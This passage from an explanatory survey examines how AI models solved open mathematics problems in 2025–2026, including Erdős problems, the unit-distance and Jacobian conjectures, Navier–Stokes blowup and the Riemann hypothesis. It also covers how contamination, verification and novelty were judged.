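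The repeated solutions are also evidence about whether the model retrieved its proofs from training data. Problem 126 concerns the number of primes that divide at least one sum of two numbers from a set of $n$ different whole numbers. Erdős and Turán proved in 1934 that this number grows at least as fast as a constant times $\log n$, and Erdős later asked for any faster rate. GPT-6 Astra proved rates of $n^{1/8}$, $n^{1/3}$ and $n^{1/2}$ by three different arguments. A model repeating one hidden proof from its training data would be unlikely to produce three proofs of different strength.

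The offline library may not have contributed much either. Adamczewski had tried the same library on the 492 OEIS questions, which he turned into a separate benchmark in *OEIS Open* (2026) with a limit of $50 per question. Being able to look up papers during the attempt made no difference to accuracy there, though the models had presumably learned many of the same papers in training.

### Sets with distinct subset sums

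Problem 1 is the oldest of the five. Erdős, who called it "perhaps my first serious problem", dated it to 1931, when he was 18. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which different selections always have different totals. The set 1, 2, 4, 8 has this property, because its 16 selections, counting the empty one, give each total from 0 to 15 exactly once. So does the set 3, 5, 6, 7, whose largest number is smaller. The question is how small the largest member $N$ of such a set can be if the set has $n$ members.

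It can't be very small. There are $2^n$ selections, and no total exceeds $nN$, so

$$nN+1\ge 2^n,$$

which makes $N$ at least roughly $2^n/n$. Erdős and Leo Moser improved this to a constant times $2^n/\sqrt{n}$. In the other direction, the powers of two give $N=\tfrac12\cdot 2^n$, and in 1998 Tom Bohman found sets with $N$ at about $0.22\cdot 2^n$. Erdős conjectured that this fraction can't shrink forever. In his view there was some positive constant $c$ such that $N\ge c\cdot 2^n$ for every set of this kind.

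GPT-6 Astra proved him wrong by showing that for any positive fraction $\epsilon$, however small, there are sets with $N\le\epsilon\cdot 2^n$. The model needed a method that could push the fraction below any positive number, since one set better than Bohman's would only have lowered the 0.22 a little. It used linear algebra to build larger and larger square arrays of fractions whose determinants tend to zero. (A determinant measures how much an array stretches or shrinks space.) Each array then yields large sets with the required property. The proof doesn't show how large a set must be to get below a given $\epsilon$, although Bloom thinks a little more work could extract this.

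While trying to understand the argument, Bloom rewrote it in terms of lattices (regular grids of points), which he found more natural. He describes his explanations of all five solutions as placeholders until experts have digested the proofs. The Lean verification is already enough to count against the stored-solution claim, since mathematicians had worked on this conjecture for decades and the literature contained no disproof to copy.

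### Seventeen solved by the end of October

The score of 2 out of 68 soon understated what AI could do with the list. As of October 29, 2026, the web page for Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark reported solutions to 17 of the 68 conjectures. That count includes solutions by anyone using any method, so it isn't one model's score. Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release on October 6.

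In that release, OpenAI partly answered Tao's complaint by publishing 722 papers by an internal model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company sorted the papers into 372 groups and said it had given the model about 4,000 problems. Those figures give a success rate of about 9%, which could not be calculated for earlier announcements because they left out the number of problems attempted.

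Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI describes 63% of the 372 as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases. Full solutions alone would be about 6% of the problems attempted. By October 10, 42% of the 372 had a complete Lean proof. OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics.

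The company disclosed less about computing time and human involvement. It released prompts for only ten results, along with summaries of the model's reasoning. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the computing for the average result at roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. This figure appears to leave out the failures. If they took as long as the successes, OpenAI used about 32 hours per published result. Adamczewski and Bloom's estimate of roughly $10,000 per solved conjecture does include failures, so it isn't comparable to the three-hour figure.

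A total is also less informative than a list fixed in advance. Leech and colleagues note that an earlier OpenAI announcement had a success rate of 45%. The company may have moved on to harder problems since then, so the drop from 45% to 9% doesn't mean the model got worse. Bloom's 68 conjectures are a better check because he chose them before the release, without knowing which ones the model would solve.

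### Conjectures picked at random

Even Bloom's list reflects one person's taste in problems. To avoid that, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (*Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, 2026) collected conjectures from mathematics preprints, most of them posted since February 2026. They called the collection OpenConjecture, then drew 200 papers from it at random and took one conjecture from each.

GPT-5.6 Sol tried every conjecture first, with the full paper and web access. GPT-5.6 Sol Pro then tried the unresolved ones, and GPT-6 Astra Pro tried those that still remained. These two models were given the earlier attempts but couldn't search the web. The median attempt cost less than $2 in every round. Together the models proposed answers to 125 of the 200 conjectures, 70 with counterexamples and 55 with proofs.

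No expert checked these solutions. Each model reviewed its own solutions in a new instance, and 84% passed. A model may repeat its mistakes when it marks its own work, as o3-mini did on the 2025 USAMO. Jenne and colleagues warn against treating their figures as rates of newly solved problems.

They also had models rate how novel the counterexamples were. In the first two rounds, the models rated about 60% of the counterexamples that passed review as "off-the-shelf", meaning a specialist would have them on a standard list of things to try, and the rest as standard constructions. In the third round, they rated five of the six counterexamples as "nontrivial modifications" of known objects. No counterexample in any round received the top rating, "genuinely novel". These ratings are again models' opinions, and nobody tested whether specialists would agree.

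Some counterexamples relied on careless wording. One was the trivial group, which has a single element, and another was a graph with a single point, which the model labeled a "literal counterexample". The people who made these conjectures probably meant to exclude such cases but didn't write that down. Tsoukalas and colleagues had the same problem with Problem 125. Their harness first solved it using an unintended reading of "density", and they had to correct the statement before the harness solved it again.

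The proofs have a different weakness. Some of the conjectures were no longer open, despite two rounds of filtering by models. For nine of the proofs, a later preprint had already settled the conjecture, and the model also gave an independent argument in only three of those nine. Other proofs followed almost immediately from published results. The model may therefore have looked up the answer in some of the first-round successes. FrontierMath Erdős largely ruled this out by using Bloom's conjectures and giving models no web access.

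Of the tests on open problems, this study fits the template claim best. A template-matcher would try the standard objects first, but so would a sensible mathematician. The study also can't show whether the models could have managed something harder on conjectures that an easy example had already refuted.

### Why the success rates differ

The results range from 3% to over 60%, but they don't contradict each other.

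| Problems | Selection | Check | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Erdős, one attempt each | Bloom's choice of the hardest and most interesting | Lean | 2 of 68 (3%) |
| Erdős statements | Whatever contributors had translated into Lean | Lean, and experts on the wording | 9 of 353 (2.5%) |
| OEIS questions | Automatic translation | Lean, and people on the wording | 44 of 492 (9%) |
| OpenAI's October release | OpenAI's choice | Lean for 42% of the results | 372 of about 4,000 (9%), some partial |
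| OpenConjecture | Random | The same model | 125 of 200 proposed (62.5%) |

Much of the difference comes from how hard people had already tried to solve the problems. A conjecture in a recent preprint may be a passing remark that nobody has tested, and Jenne and colleagues point out that authors also publish conjectures they expect progress on. Bloom's conjectures have survived decades of attempts, so someone would almost certainly have found an easy counterexample to one long ago. This may also be why counterexamples made up 56% of the proposed solutions in OpenConjecture but only 21% of the results in OpenAI's release.

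Models with similar success rates can also differ greatly in ability. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 2.5% came from a mixed collection that included neglected questions, while GPT-6 Astra's 3% came from a selection of the hardest. People had also been running AI on Erdős problems since 2025, so in August 2026 Bloom could choose only from problems that earlier models had not solved.

Newness by itself doesn't explain the 3% score, because GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the ten unpublished problems in First Proof's October batch. Each of those problems had a short proof that a person had already found. Bloom's 68 conjectures had no known proofs, because Bloom included only problems that mathematicians hadn't solved by August.

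## Famous open problems settled with AI, 2025 and 2026

A model's attempts at the 68 conjectures on Bloom's list usually failed, but the results that made headlines were AI solutions to individual famous problems. To judge whether such a solution shows that AI can handle novelty, readers need to know what the problem was, what the AI produced, how much people steered it, who checked the result, and how much of the argument had already been published.

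### Solutions that were already in the literature

After the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, mathematicians who had dismissed language models as too error-prone started trying them out, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). That October Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, posted that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven more. Bloom objected that the post badly misrepresented what had happened, and Weil deleted it. Bloom's website had listed the problems as open because he didn't know of a paper that solved them, but GPT-5 had found existing papers that did.

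OpenAI's researchers had used the model to search the literature, sending it thousands of queries. Anyone could check the results by reading the papers it found, and all the mathematics in those papers was other people's work. The search was still useful because a solution may be in an old paper that uses different notation and never mentions Erdős.

This was retrieval, but for a few hours it was mistaken for discovery because readers assumed that a problem listed as "open" on a website had no published solution. The same mistake is less likely in the later cases, which concern problems so well known that specialists would almost certainly have heard of a published solution. But a little-known paper could still contain the hardest step of a proof, as the 2011 preprint did for one FrontierMath problem.

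### Unit distances

Suppose you want to place $n$ points on a flat sheet so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart. A row of points with unit spacing has $n-1$ such pairs, and a square grid with unit spacing has nearly $2n$. In 1946 Erdős did better with a finer grid, where points one unit apart are several grid steps apart. With spacing $1/\sqrt{65}$, two points are one unit apart whenever they are $a$ steps apart in one direction and $b$ in the other, with $a^2+b^2=65$. Since $65=1^2+8^2=4^2+7^2$, every point far enough from the edge is one unit from 16 others, which makes nearly $8n$ pairs.

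The number 65 works well because of how it factors in the Gaussian integers, the numbers $a+bi$ with $a$ and $b$ whole and $i^2=-1$. There $5=(2+i)(2-i)$ and $13=(3+2i)(3-2i)$. Taking one factor from each pair and multiplying gives four numbers, $4\pm 7i$ and $8\pm i$, and quarter turns of these give all 16 directions. Another suitable prime, such as 17, doubles the number of partners to 32. But every new prime has to be larger than the last, so the grid must grow much faster than the number of partners. Erdős's construction gives about

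$$n^{1+c/\log\log n}$$

pairs for some constant $c$, and the extra term in the exponent shrinks toward zero as $n$ grows. He conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better. Nobody found one in eight decades, and most experts agreed with him, as Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports.

On May 20, 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had found a counterexample. It consists of arrangements with at least $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs for infinitely many $n$, where $\delta > 0$ is fixed. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes the problem as simple to explain and mathematically deep.

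The proof moves from plane geometry to number theory. As the website Live in the Future explains, the model replaced the Gaussian integers with richer algebraic number fields, formed by adding the roots of a polynomial to the ordinary fractions. A number in such a field has several complex values, one for each way of choosing the roots. One value can give a point's position in the plane, and bounding the other values leaves only finitely many points.

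In a field with $d$ pairs of such values, a suitable prime splits into $d$ pairs of factors, compared with one pair in the Gaussian integers. There are $2^d$ ways to choose one factor from each pair. Fixing one of these fields and adding more primes, as Erdős did with the Gaussian integers, fails because the primes still get larger and the exponent still falls to 1.

It works to keep the primes fixed and let $d$ grow. Suppose there are about $A^d$ points and each has about $B^d$ partners, where $A$ and $B$ stay fixed and $B$ is greater than 1. The number of pairs is then about

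$$n\cdot B^d = n^{1+\log B/\log A},$$

and the extra exponent no longer shrinks. With $A=1000$ and $B=2$, for example, it would be about 0.1. (It can never exceed 1/3, because Spencer, Szemerédi and Trotter proved in 1984 that the number of pairs is at most a constant times $n^{4/3}$.)

This plan requires infinitely many fields of increasing degree in which the same small primes split and the points don't become too sparse. The proof gets them from Golod–Shafarevich theory, a tool from the 1960s for building infinite towers of fields, each containing the one below.

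Both halves of the argument build on earlier work. Erdős had already used the simplest field of the right kind, and the towers were in the literature, though in a specialty that people who study arrangements of points rarely work in. A model that only replaced Erdős's field with a richer one would not have improved on his rate.

People seem to have contributed little to the search itself. According to Scientific American, OpenAI's team gave the conjecture to a language model trained for general reasoning. The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, and the mathematician Will Sawin then refined the result. Training-data contamination is a very poor explanation, because someone would have to have published a disproof of a famous conjecture without the experts who believed it noticing.

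### The Jacobian conjecture and OpenAI's August results

The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, was that every polynomial map whose Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant has an inverse that is also a polynomial map. For example, the map that sends $(x,y)$ to $(x+y^2,\,y)$ has a Jacobian determinant of 1 everywhere, so it preserves area, and its inverse sends $(x,y)$ to $(x-y^2,\,y)$.

By July 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Fable had helped to find a counterexample in three dimensions. Adding variables that the map leaves unchanged extends it to any higher dimension, but it doesn't cover two dimensions. The human role included encouragement in the prompt, according to a footnote in Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026).

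A counterexample of this kind is unusually easy to check. One computes the determinant and finds two different points that the map sends to the same place, which shows that the map has no inverse. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), Tao noted that the counterexample was extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force, so blind search is a weak explanation for its discovery. But a formula contains much less evidence of its origins than a proof does, so it is harder to tell which earlier ideas led to it.

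In August OpenAI announced ten results from its Astra model. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, quotes the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown as saying that mathematics wasn't solved and that Astra wasn't building new branches of it. His assessment matches the new-idea claim almost exactly, though he had an incentive to praise the model.

### Two thirds of the zeros

The same month brought a result about the Riemann zeta function. For a complex number $s$ with real part greater than 1, the function is

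$$\zeta(s)=1+\frac{1}{2^s}+\frac{1}{3^s}+\frac{1}{4^s}+\cdots,$$

and there is a standard way to extend it to other values of $s$. The points where it equals zero determine how the primes are distributed. Apart from some well-understood zeros at negative even numbers, Riemann suspected in 1859 that every zero has real part exactly 1/2. These points form a vertical line called the critical line.

Mathematicians had not proved this, but they had shown that at least 41.6% of the zeros are on the line. An unreleased research version of Claude raised that lower bound to 67.2%.

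Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who isn't a mathematician, had told Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis itself. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and for a day and a half it coordinated about 60 copies of itself, which ran thousands of numerical checks and reviewed one another's work. Two of the copies developed the key ideas, while 30 tried to come up with new ones and failed. Sumner mostly sent messages such as "keep going", which seem to have helped Claude get past its doubts that it could make progress.

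The proof treats the zeros as contributions to one quadratic form, an expression that can take positive and negative values. Zeros on the line produce positive directions and zeros off it produce negative ones. Claude then used an inequality that limits the number of directions in terms of two averages. A simple inequality of this kind says that if real numbers $\lambda_1,\ldots,\lambda_k$ have a positive sum, then

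$$\text{the number of positive } \lambda_i \;\ge\; \frac{(\lambda_1+\cdots+\lambda_k)^2}{\lambda_1^2+\cdots+\lambda_k^2}.$$

For the numbers 3, 2, 1 and −1, the right-hand side is 25/15, so at least two of them must be positive. If you can compute the two sums, you can get a lower bound on how many numbers are positive without knowing the individual numbers.

The averages came from earlier work. Baluyot, Goldston, Suriajaya and Turnage-Butterbaugh had recently removed the assumption of the Riemann hypothesis from a 1973 technique of Montgomery's. Claude combined their results with a 2000 paper by Bombieri. Anthropic credits the model with deciding to handle the zeros on and off the line together. This is close to a textbook example of recombination, and the results were recent enough that perhaps nobody had yet thought to combine them.

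Copies of Claude downloaded 54 papers to check that the result was new. Two Anthropic mathematicians then studied the proof, the outside experts Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston examined it at short notice, and a Lean version passed the Comparator check. Anthropic didn't expect the technique to lead to a proof of the full hypothesis. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* went further and said the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than it had been a week earlier.

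### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids with friction, such as water or honey. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a three-dimensional flow that starts smooth always stays smooth, or whether its speed can become infinite somewhere in a finite time. This is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for each.

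On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had found a flow that becomes infinite, or "blows up". Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* gives the most detailed account. About 10,000 agents running on an internal model worked for 88 hours and exchanged almost five million messages. Another model then wrote the proof in Lean in 17 hours. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck put the computing cost at several million dollars. People chose the problem and organized the groups of agents.

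The strategy comes from Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They build a flow out of infinitely many layers, each at a finer scale than the last. Tao (2026) explains that the coarse layers amplify the finer ones exponentially, while the finer layers hardly affect the coarse ones. If each layer takes, say, half as long as the previous one to become dominant, infinitely many layers can do so in a finite time.

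Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had used this method to make related equations blow up, but only by stirring the fluid with a force that became rough when they added the layers together. The prize problem allows only a smooth force, and the AI systems' contribution was to carry the cascade through with one. Tao (2026), in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, presents the new work on fluids as building on that of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the prize problem, called the two of them the heroes of the story.

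Lean confirms that the theorem is true, but its check may not cover the written proof. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), a guide to sources on AI proofs, summarizes a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that OpenAI's Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. Anyone who reads the written proof to learn how the agents solved the problem may therefore be reading a different argument from the one Lean checked.

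### The dispute over the origins of the proof

Twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had announced blowup with a smooth force for several related equations, including the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. They had used various AI models, including OpenAI's, and had a Lean-verified proof for Euler by August 22. They had planned to polish their papers but rushed them out after word of their progress reached OpenAI.

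Buckmaster's statement appears to suggest that OpenAI's researchers or agents may have seen and benefited from the work he and Alpöge had done with OpenAI's models. OpenAI says it set its agents on the Euler and Navier–Stokes equations because it had heard rumors that the two had solved a Millennium Prize problem. It concedes that Buckmaster and Alpöge were first to the Euler result but claims the Navier–Stokes result for itself. In *After Math*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) describe the debate over credit that followed.

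This contamination question is unusual because the possible source is unpublished work that passed through the developer's own servers. Checking the model's knowledge cutoff or searching the literature wouldn't detect that. Similar proofs wouldn't be conclusive either, since both teams relied on work by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa and might have taken the same next step independently. OpenAI's records of what its staff and agents could read would be much better evidence.

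Even in the account least favorable to OpenAI, its agents had no finished solution to copy. Buckmaster and Alpöge hadn't quite solved the prize problem, although they say they had an unverified proof for a somewhat easier version of Navier–Stokes. But a leak could have given the agents the trick for making the force smooth, which was the main obstacle. The rumor alone was also useful, because a team that believes a rival has succeeded has more reason to spend millions of dollars on an approach.

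In November the pair went beyond the prize version by removing the force. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports a readable proof for Euler, written with Matei Coiculescu and heavy AI assistance, and a rougher one for Navier–Stokes. Both come with Lean proofs. The Navier–Stokes proof follows a route experts had thought might work. A computer finds a flow that almost repeats itself at smaller and smaller scales, and a rigorous argument then shows that an exact solution lies nearby.

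### The quasi-Riemann hypothesis

On October 6 OpenAI released its large collection of results. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) singles out the proof named in its title. The Riemann hypothesis is the claim that every nontrivial zero of the Riemann zeta function has real part 1/2. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is the weaker claim that, for some number $B$ below 1, no zero has a real part greater than $B$. Nobody had proved this for any $B$, because the regions known to be free of zeros narrowed higher up in the complex plane. OpenAI's model proved it with $B=7/8$.

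A simple formula predicts the number of primes up to $x$ with an error of roughly $x^B$ at most. For $x=10^{24}$, ignoring smaller factors, the full hypothesis limits the error to about $10^{12}$ and the new result limits it to about $10^{21}$. Any fixed $B$ below 1 is still enough for many purposes. The number theorist Maksym Radziwiłł told Quanta Magazine that most consequences of the Riemann hypothesis already follow from the weaker version.

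One way to look for zeros is through the Möbius function $\mu(n)$. It is 0 if a square larger than 1 divides $n$. Otherwise it is 1 if $n$ has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. For real part greater than 1,

$$\frac{1}{\zeta(s)}=\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\frac{\mu(n)}{n^s}.$$

$1/\zeta$ is infinite wherever $\zeta$ is zero. If the running total of $\mu(n)$ up to $X$ grows no faster than about $X^B$, then $1/\zeta$ is finite to the right of $B$, so $\zeta$ has no zeros there. If coin flips replaced the values of $\mu(n)$, the total would be about $\sqrt X$, which corresponds to the full Riemann hypothesis. The hard part is proving that the signs of $\mu(n)$ cancel.

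OpenAI's proof approaches the problem indirectly, using the numbers $a+b\omega$, where $\omega$ is a complex cube root of 1, and L-functions, which are relatives of the zeta function with extra periodic factors. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) outlines the main idea. The proof multiplies the Möbius values by symbols that record how numbers behave with respect to sixth powers. Poisson summation, a standard transformation, then merges these into cubic Gauss sums, which are sums of complex numbers built from cubes. Kubota and Patterson had shown that such sums are the coefficients of a cubic theta function, which is highly symmetric. The symmetry turns the difficult problem about sixth powers into one about squares, for which good average bounds already exist.

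Liu (2026), in *Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis*, explains how this leads to 7/8. The proof computes one average of theta coefficients in two ways. As a parameter $Z$ grows, the first calculation shows that the average is no larger than about $Z^{3/16}$. The second breaks the average into a main term and others, and a zero with real part $\beta$ would contribute about

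$$Z^{\beta-11/16}$$

to the main term. If $\beta$ were 0.9, this would be $Z^{0.2125}$, which eventually exceeds $Z^{0.1875}$, the limit from the first calculation. The two sizes agree exactly when $\beta=7/8$, so any zero beyond that leads to a contradiction. Most of the hard work goes into showing that the other terms are too small to cancel the main one.

The proof reaches 7/8 in two stages. Its bound depends on a length $\ell$, which measures how many extra prime factors the average includes, through

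$$B=\frac{11}{12}-\frac{\ell}{4}.$$

Without the extra primes the bound is 11/12, and OpenAI's choice of $\ell=1/6$ gives 7/8. Liu adjusted this and the other parameters, with help from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and reduced the bound to about 0.874957. He proved that the estimates in his system can't give anything better. So the model had come within 0.00005 of the best value these estimates allow, and a substantially smaller bound will need a new ingredient.

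Other people soon built on the method, sometimes accepting a weaker bound to get a shorter proof or a more general theorem:

| Work | No zeros with real part above | Applies to | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 7/8 = 0.875 | Zeta and all Dirichlet L-functions | Internal model wrote the proof |
| Liu | About 0.874957 | The same functions | Helped to search, draft and audit |
| *Proof of the Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using Q[i]* | 599/600 ≈ 0.9983 | The zeta function of the Gaussian numbers, and so the ordinary one | Wrote the first proof from the author's idea |
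| Thorner | 5999/6000 ≈ 0.9998 | The zeta function of every number field | Generated the proof and verified it in Lean |

*Proof of the Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using Q[i]* (2026) takes a related but shorter route, and its author improved the model's proof. Thorner (2026), in *A quasi-Riemann hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions*, followed the strategy of separate work on a conjecture of Artin's and used a system called AxiomProver. These follow-ups are also a useful check, because it is hard to generalize or simplify an argument that doesn't work.

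OpenAI also published a Lean version of the 7/8 theorem for the zeta function and its relatives, though Liu notes that it leaves out the applications later in the paper. Alexander Dunn of Georgia Tech, who was reviewing the proofs with other number theorists, believed that a companion manuscript with the 11/12 bound was correct.

The proof uses techniques that Dunn and Radziwiłł had developed for another problem. Dunn said in Georgia Tech's *Dunn’s Research Contributes to OpenAI’s Proof of the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis* that it was unexpected to see them there, and he told Quanta Magazine that the proof was "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Mathematicians had long expected such a result to need new concepts, but it did not. Dunn and Radziwiłł hadn't seen that their techniques could be used this way, so the model can't have learned the connection from their papers.

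### The other October results

Torres's guide says that most of the October results came from a single prompt, which leaves little room for human steering beyond the choice of problems. The results include claimed solutions to problems that specialists in many fields would recognize, such as whether five colors are enough to color the plane so that no two points one unit apart have the same color. (They aren't, according to the proof.)

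Verification was uneven. Xie examined 38 of the 372 groups of papers, chosen for the prominence of their problems. He recorded a Lean proof of the main theorem for 19 of the 38, but didn't run the proofs himself. He lists rediscovery without citation as one of several recurring patterns, and the referees of First Proof had noticed it too. In *oai-math-revised*, Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) found the write-ups hard to understand and their citations incomplete, and invited other mathematicians to help rewrite them.

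One short proof in the release turned out to be more important than it first appeared. It rules out Landau–Siegel zeros, hypothetical zeros of certain L-functions that lie extremely close to 1. The 7/8 theorem already excludes them, but this proof uses a different method. *On the OpenAI proof that Landau-Siegel zeros do not exist* (2026) gives a detailed human account. The argument constructs a nonzero whole number and finds upper and lower bounds for it that would contradict each other if a Landau–Siegel zero existed.

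OpenAI's version gave no numerical constants, but the human account makes the result explicit for large cases. Tao thought AI was well suited to further work of this sort, and in *An experimental AI-math challenge* (2026) he asked people to use AI tools to extract explicit bounds from each of the new proofs, partly to compare how strong the methods are.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, Alpöge released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Claude. The proof also covers the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, with no accompanying paper. According to Torres, the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

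The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, already contained an expert-vetted statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two independent tools confirmed that it proves exactly that statement. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted every step. Two of these checkers have been formally proved never to accept a false proof.

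In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, the number theorist Rubinstein (2026) reports a separate check of all 175,187 files that found no errors. On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, also working with Claude, posted a version of the proof with about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. It passed the same kinds of checks.

There is still no readable account of the whole proof. Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems, but it takes the central inequality from the Lean code and reduces it to 13 statements that the guide doesn't prove.

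Weil's theorem, the key to the FrontierMath sample problem, includes an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis for curves over finite fields. The analogue is that, for a field with $q$ elements, the numbers $\alpha$ in the formula for the number of points always have absolute value $\sqrt q$, which was $\sqrt5$ in the sample problem.

Sergei Stepanov later found a more elementary way to prove results of this kind. To bound the number $N$ of points on a curve, he constructed a polynomial that vanishes at every one of them. If it vanishes $m$ times over at each point, as $(x-1)^3$ vanishes three times at 1, and has at most $D$ zeros in total, then

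$$mN\le D, \qquad\text{so}\qquad N\le \frac{D}{m}.$$

A high multiplicity $m$ can make this bound very sharp. The method doesn't transfer directly to the ordinary primes, because it tests multiplicity by differentiating, and whole numbers have no derivative.

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length from Alpöge's announcement, which explains how he and Claude got around this. Alpöge wanted to combine two ideas from a simpler setting and guided Claude to the right analogue. They then looked at theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another, and had each lift in a long chain stand in for one unit of multiplicity. Claude suggested that the chain should have about $\sqrt X$ lifts to handle the primes up to $X$.

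By this account, the proof was a collaboration in which an expert chose the direction and the model, in his words, "far outpaced me near the finish line". Torres contrasts Alpöge's months of guided work with the single prompts behind most of OpenAI's October results. Most of the evidence about who contributed which step comes from Alpöge. He works for the company that makes Claude, but he gave away credit for a problem he had hoped to solve since his student days.

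Tao's first impression was that the proof used the full power of modern developments in arithmetic geometry and the Langlands program, a network of conjectures and theorems that connects number theory to symmetry. The proof also drew on the work of another AI. Alpöge's timeline starts with the determinant method in OpenAI's October release, which he recognized as a form of Stepanov's argument without multiplicity, and ends on November 16. In less than six weeks, an idea from one company's model had helped to produce a much greater theorem with another company's model.

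The model can't have retrieved the whole proof, because none was available. The only other recent candidate, a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, became public on the same day as Alpöge's proof and takes a different approach. Within hours, readers using AI models had reported problems in Masullo's draft.

### Single successes and success rates

These cases show that AI systems, sometimes nearly alone and sometimes with expert guidance, can settle problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades. We can't infer from them how often such attempts succeed, because companies rarely announce their failures.

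The Riemann hypothesis is less open to this objection than the other problems. Mowshowitz, citing the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, notes that people had named it for decades as the result to watch for, so it wasn't chosen as an example just because AI solved it. A week before the announcement, the forecasting site Metaculus still put the likely date of a solution at about 2035, which suggests that it wasn't an easy target either.

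But a problem named in advance can still take many attempts, and Claude's attempt in August failed. Nobody has published how many attempts Anthropic, OpenAI and others made on the hypothesis before November, or what they cost, so the proof can't be used to estimate how likely the next famous problem is to be solved.

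## What mathematicians and skeptics find new in the proofs

To judge whether a proof contains a new idea, experts have to read it and compare it with everything else they know, because a Lean certificate doesn't show this. They can notice a clever step that wouldn't show up in any score. But their standards differ, and an idea tends to look more obvious once they have seen it work.

In spring 2026, Timothy Gowers, a Cambridge mathematician and winner of the Fields Medal (the best-known prize in mathematics), gave ChatGPT 5.5 Pro open problems from a paper by Mel Nathanson (Gowers 2026, *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro*). One problem concerns a set of $k$ whole numbers and how many different sums of two of them there are. The count can be anything from $2k-1$ to $k(k+1)/2$. Nathanson had shown that numbers below $2^k$ are enough to produce every possible count, and he asked whether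 smaller numbers would do. In 17 minutes the model proved that the numbers need only grow like $k^2$. For $k=20$, $2^k$ is about a million and $k^2$ is 400.

Nathanson's construction in effect combines evenly spaced numbers with powers of 2, whose pairwise sums are all different. The model replaced the powers of 2 with a well-known, more compact set that has the same property. Gowers thinks this swap is obvious only after someone has described Nathanson's argument this way, and he can't tell whether the model did that. So experts could reasonably disagree about whether the step was routine or a small insight.

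### Gowers on counterexamples

In August, a few days after OpenAI announced its ten results, Gowers (2026) asked in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* which problems suit the models best. He noticed that almost all of the most famous problems solved by AI had been settled with examples or counterexamples, rather than proofs that something always holds. This was true of the unit distance and Jacobian conjectures, and of the two of OpenAI's ten results he discussed.

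One of those two is about coloring. Suppose you give every pair of people in a group one of $k$ colors so that no three people have all their pairs in the same color. Two colors are enough for five people but not for six. You can replace each of the five people with a group colored in other colors, so every two extra colors multiply the size by five. That gives groups of about $5^{k/2}$, or $2.24^k$, people. OpenAI's model found groups whose size grows faster than $c^k$ for any fixed $c$. Gowers hadn't necessarily expected to see this solved in his lifetime. He had once worked on the problem, in what turned out to be the right direction, so he regards the result as an example he weakly expected and not as a counterexample.

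He doubts that models are especially suited to statements of the form "there is an object such that". Mathematicians who prove general theorems also spend much of their time looking for objects, such as the right intermediate property. His explanation is that models know a great deal and can make many failed attempts. This should help them try standard examples one after another, choose an object at random, or build one step by step using a familiar method. It should help less when a solver has to guess, diagnose what went wrong and guess again, because that requires a sense of whether the work is making progress.

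Gowers calls the ability to tell good directions from bad ones a "nose". Suppose a proof takes 12 steps and each step offers ten options. There are a trillion possible paths, but someone who can rule out eight options at each step has only 4,096 left. When Gowers discussed open problems with GPT-5.6 Pro, it often reported that it had reduced the question to a narrower one, which sounded promising until it had happened five times without progress. Published proofs leave out the dead ends, so training text contains few examples of good and bad directions. A fast system also benefits less from learning to avoid bad ones.

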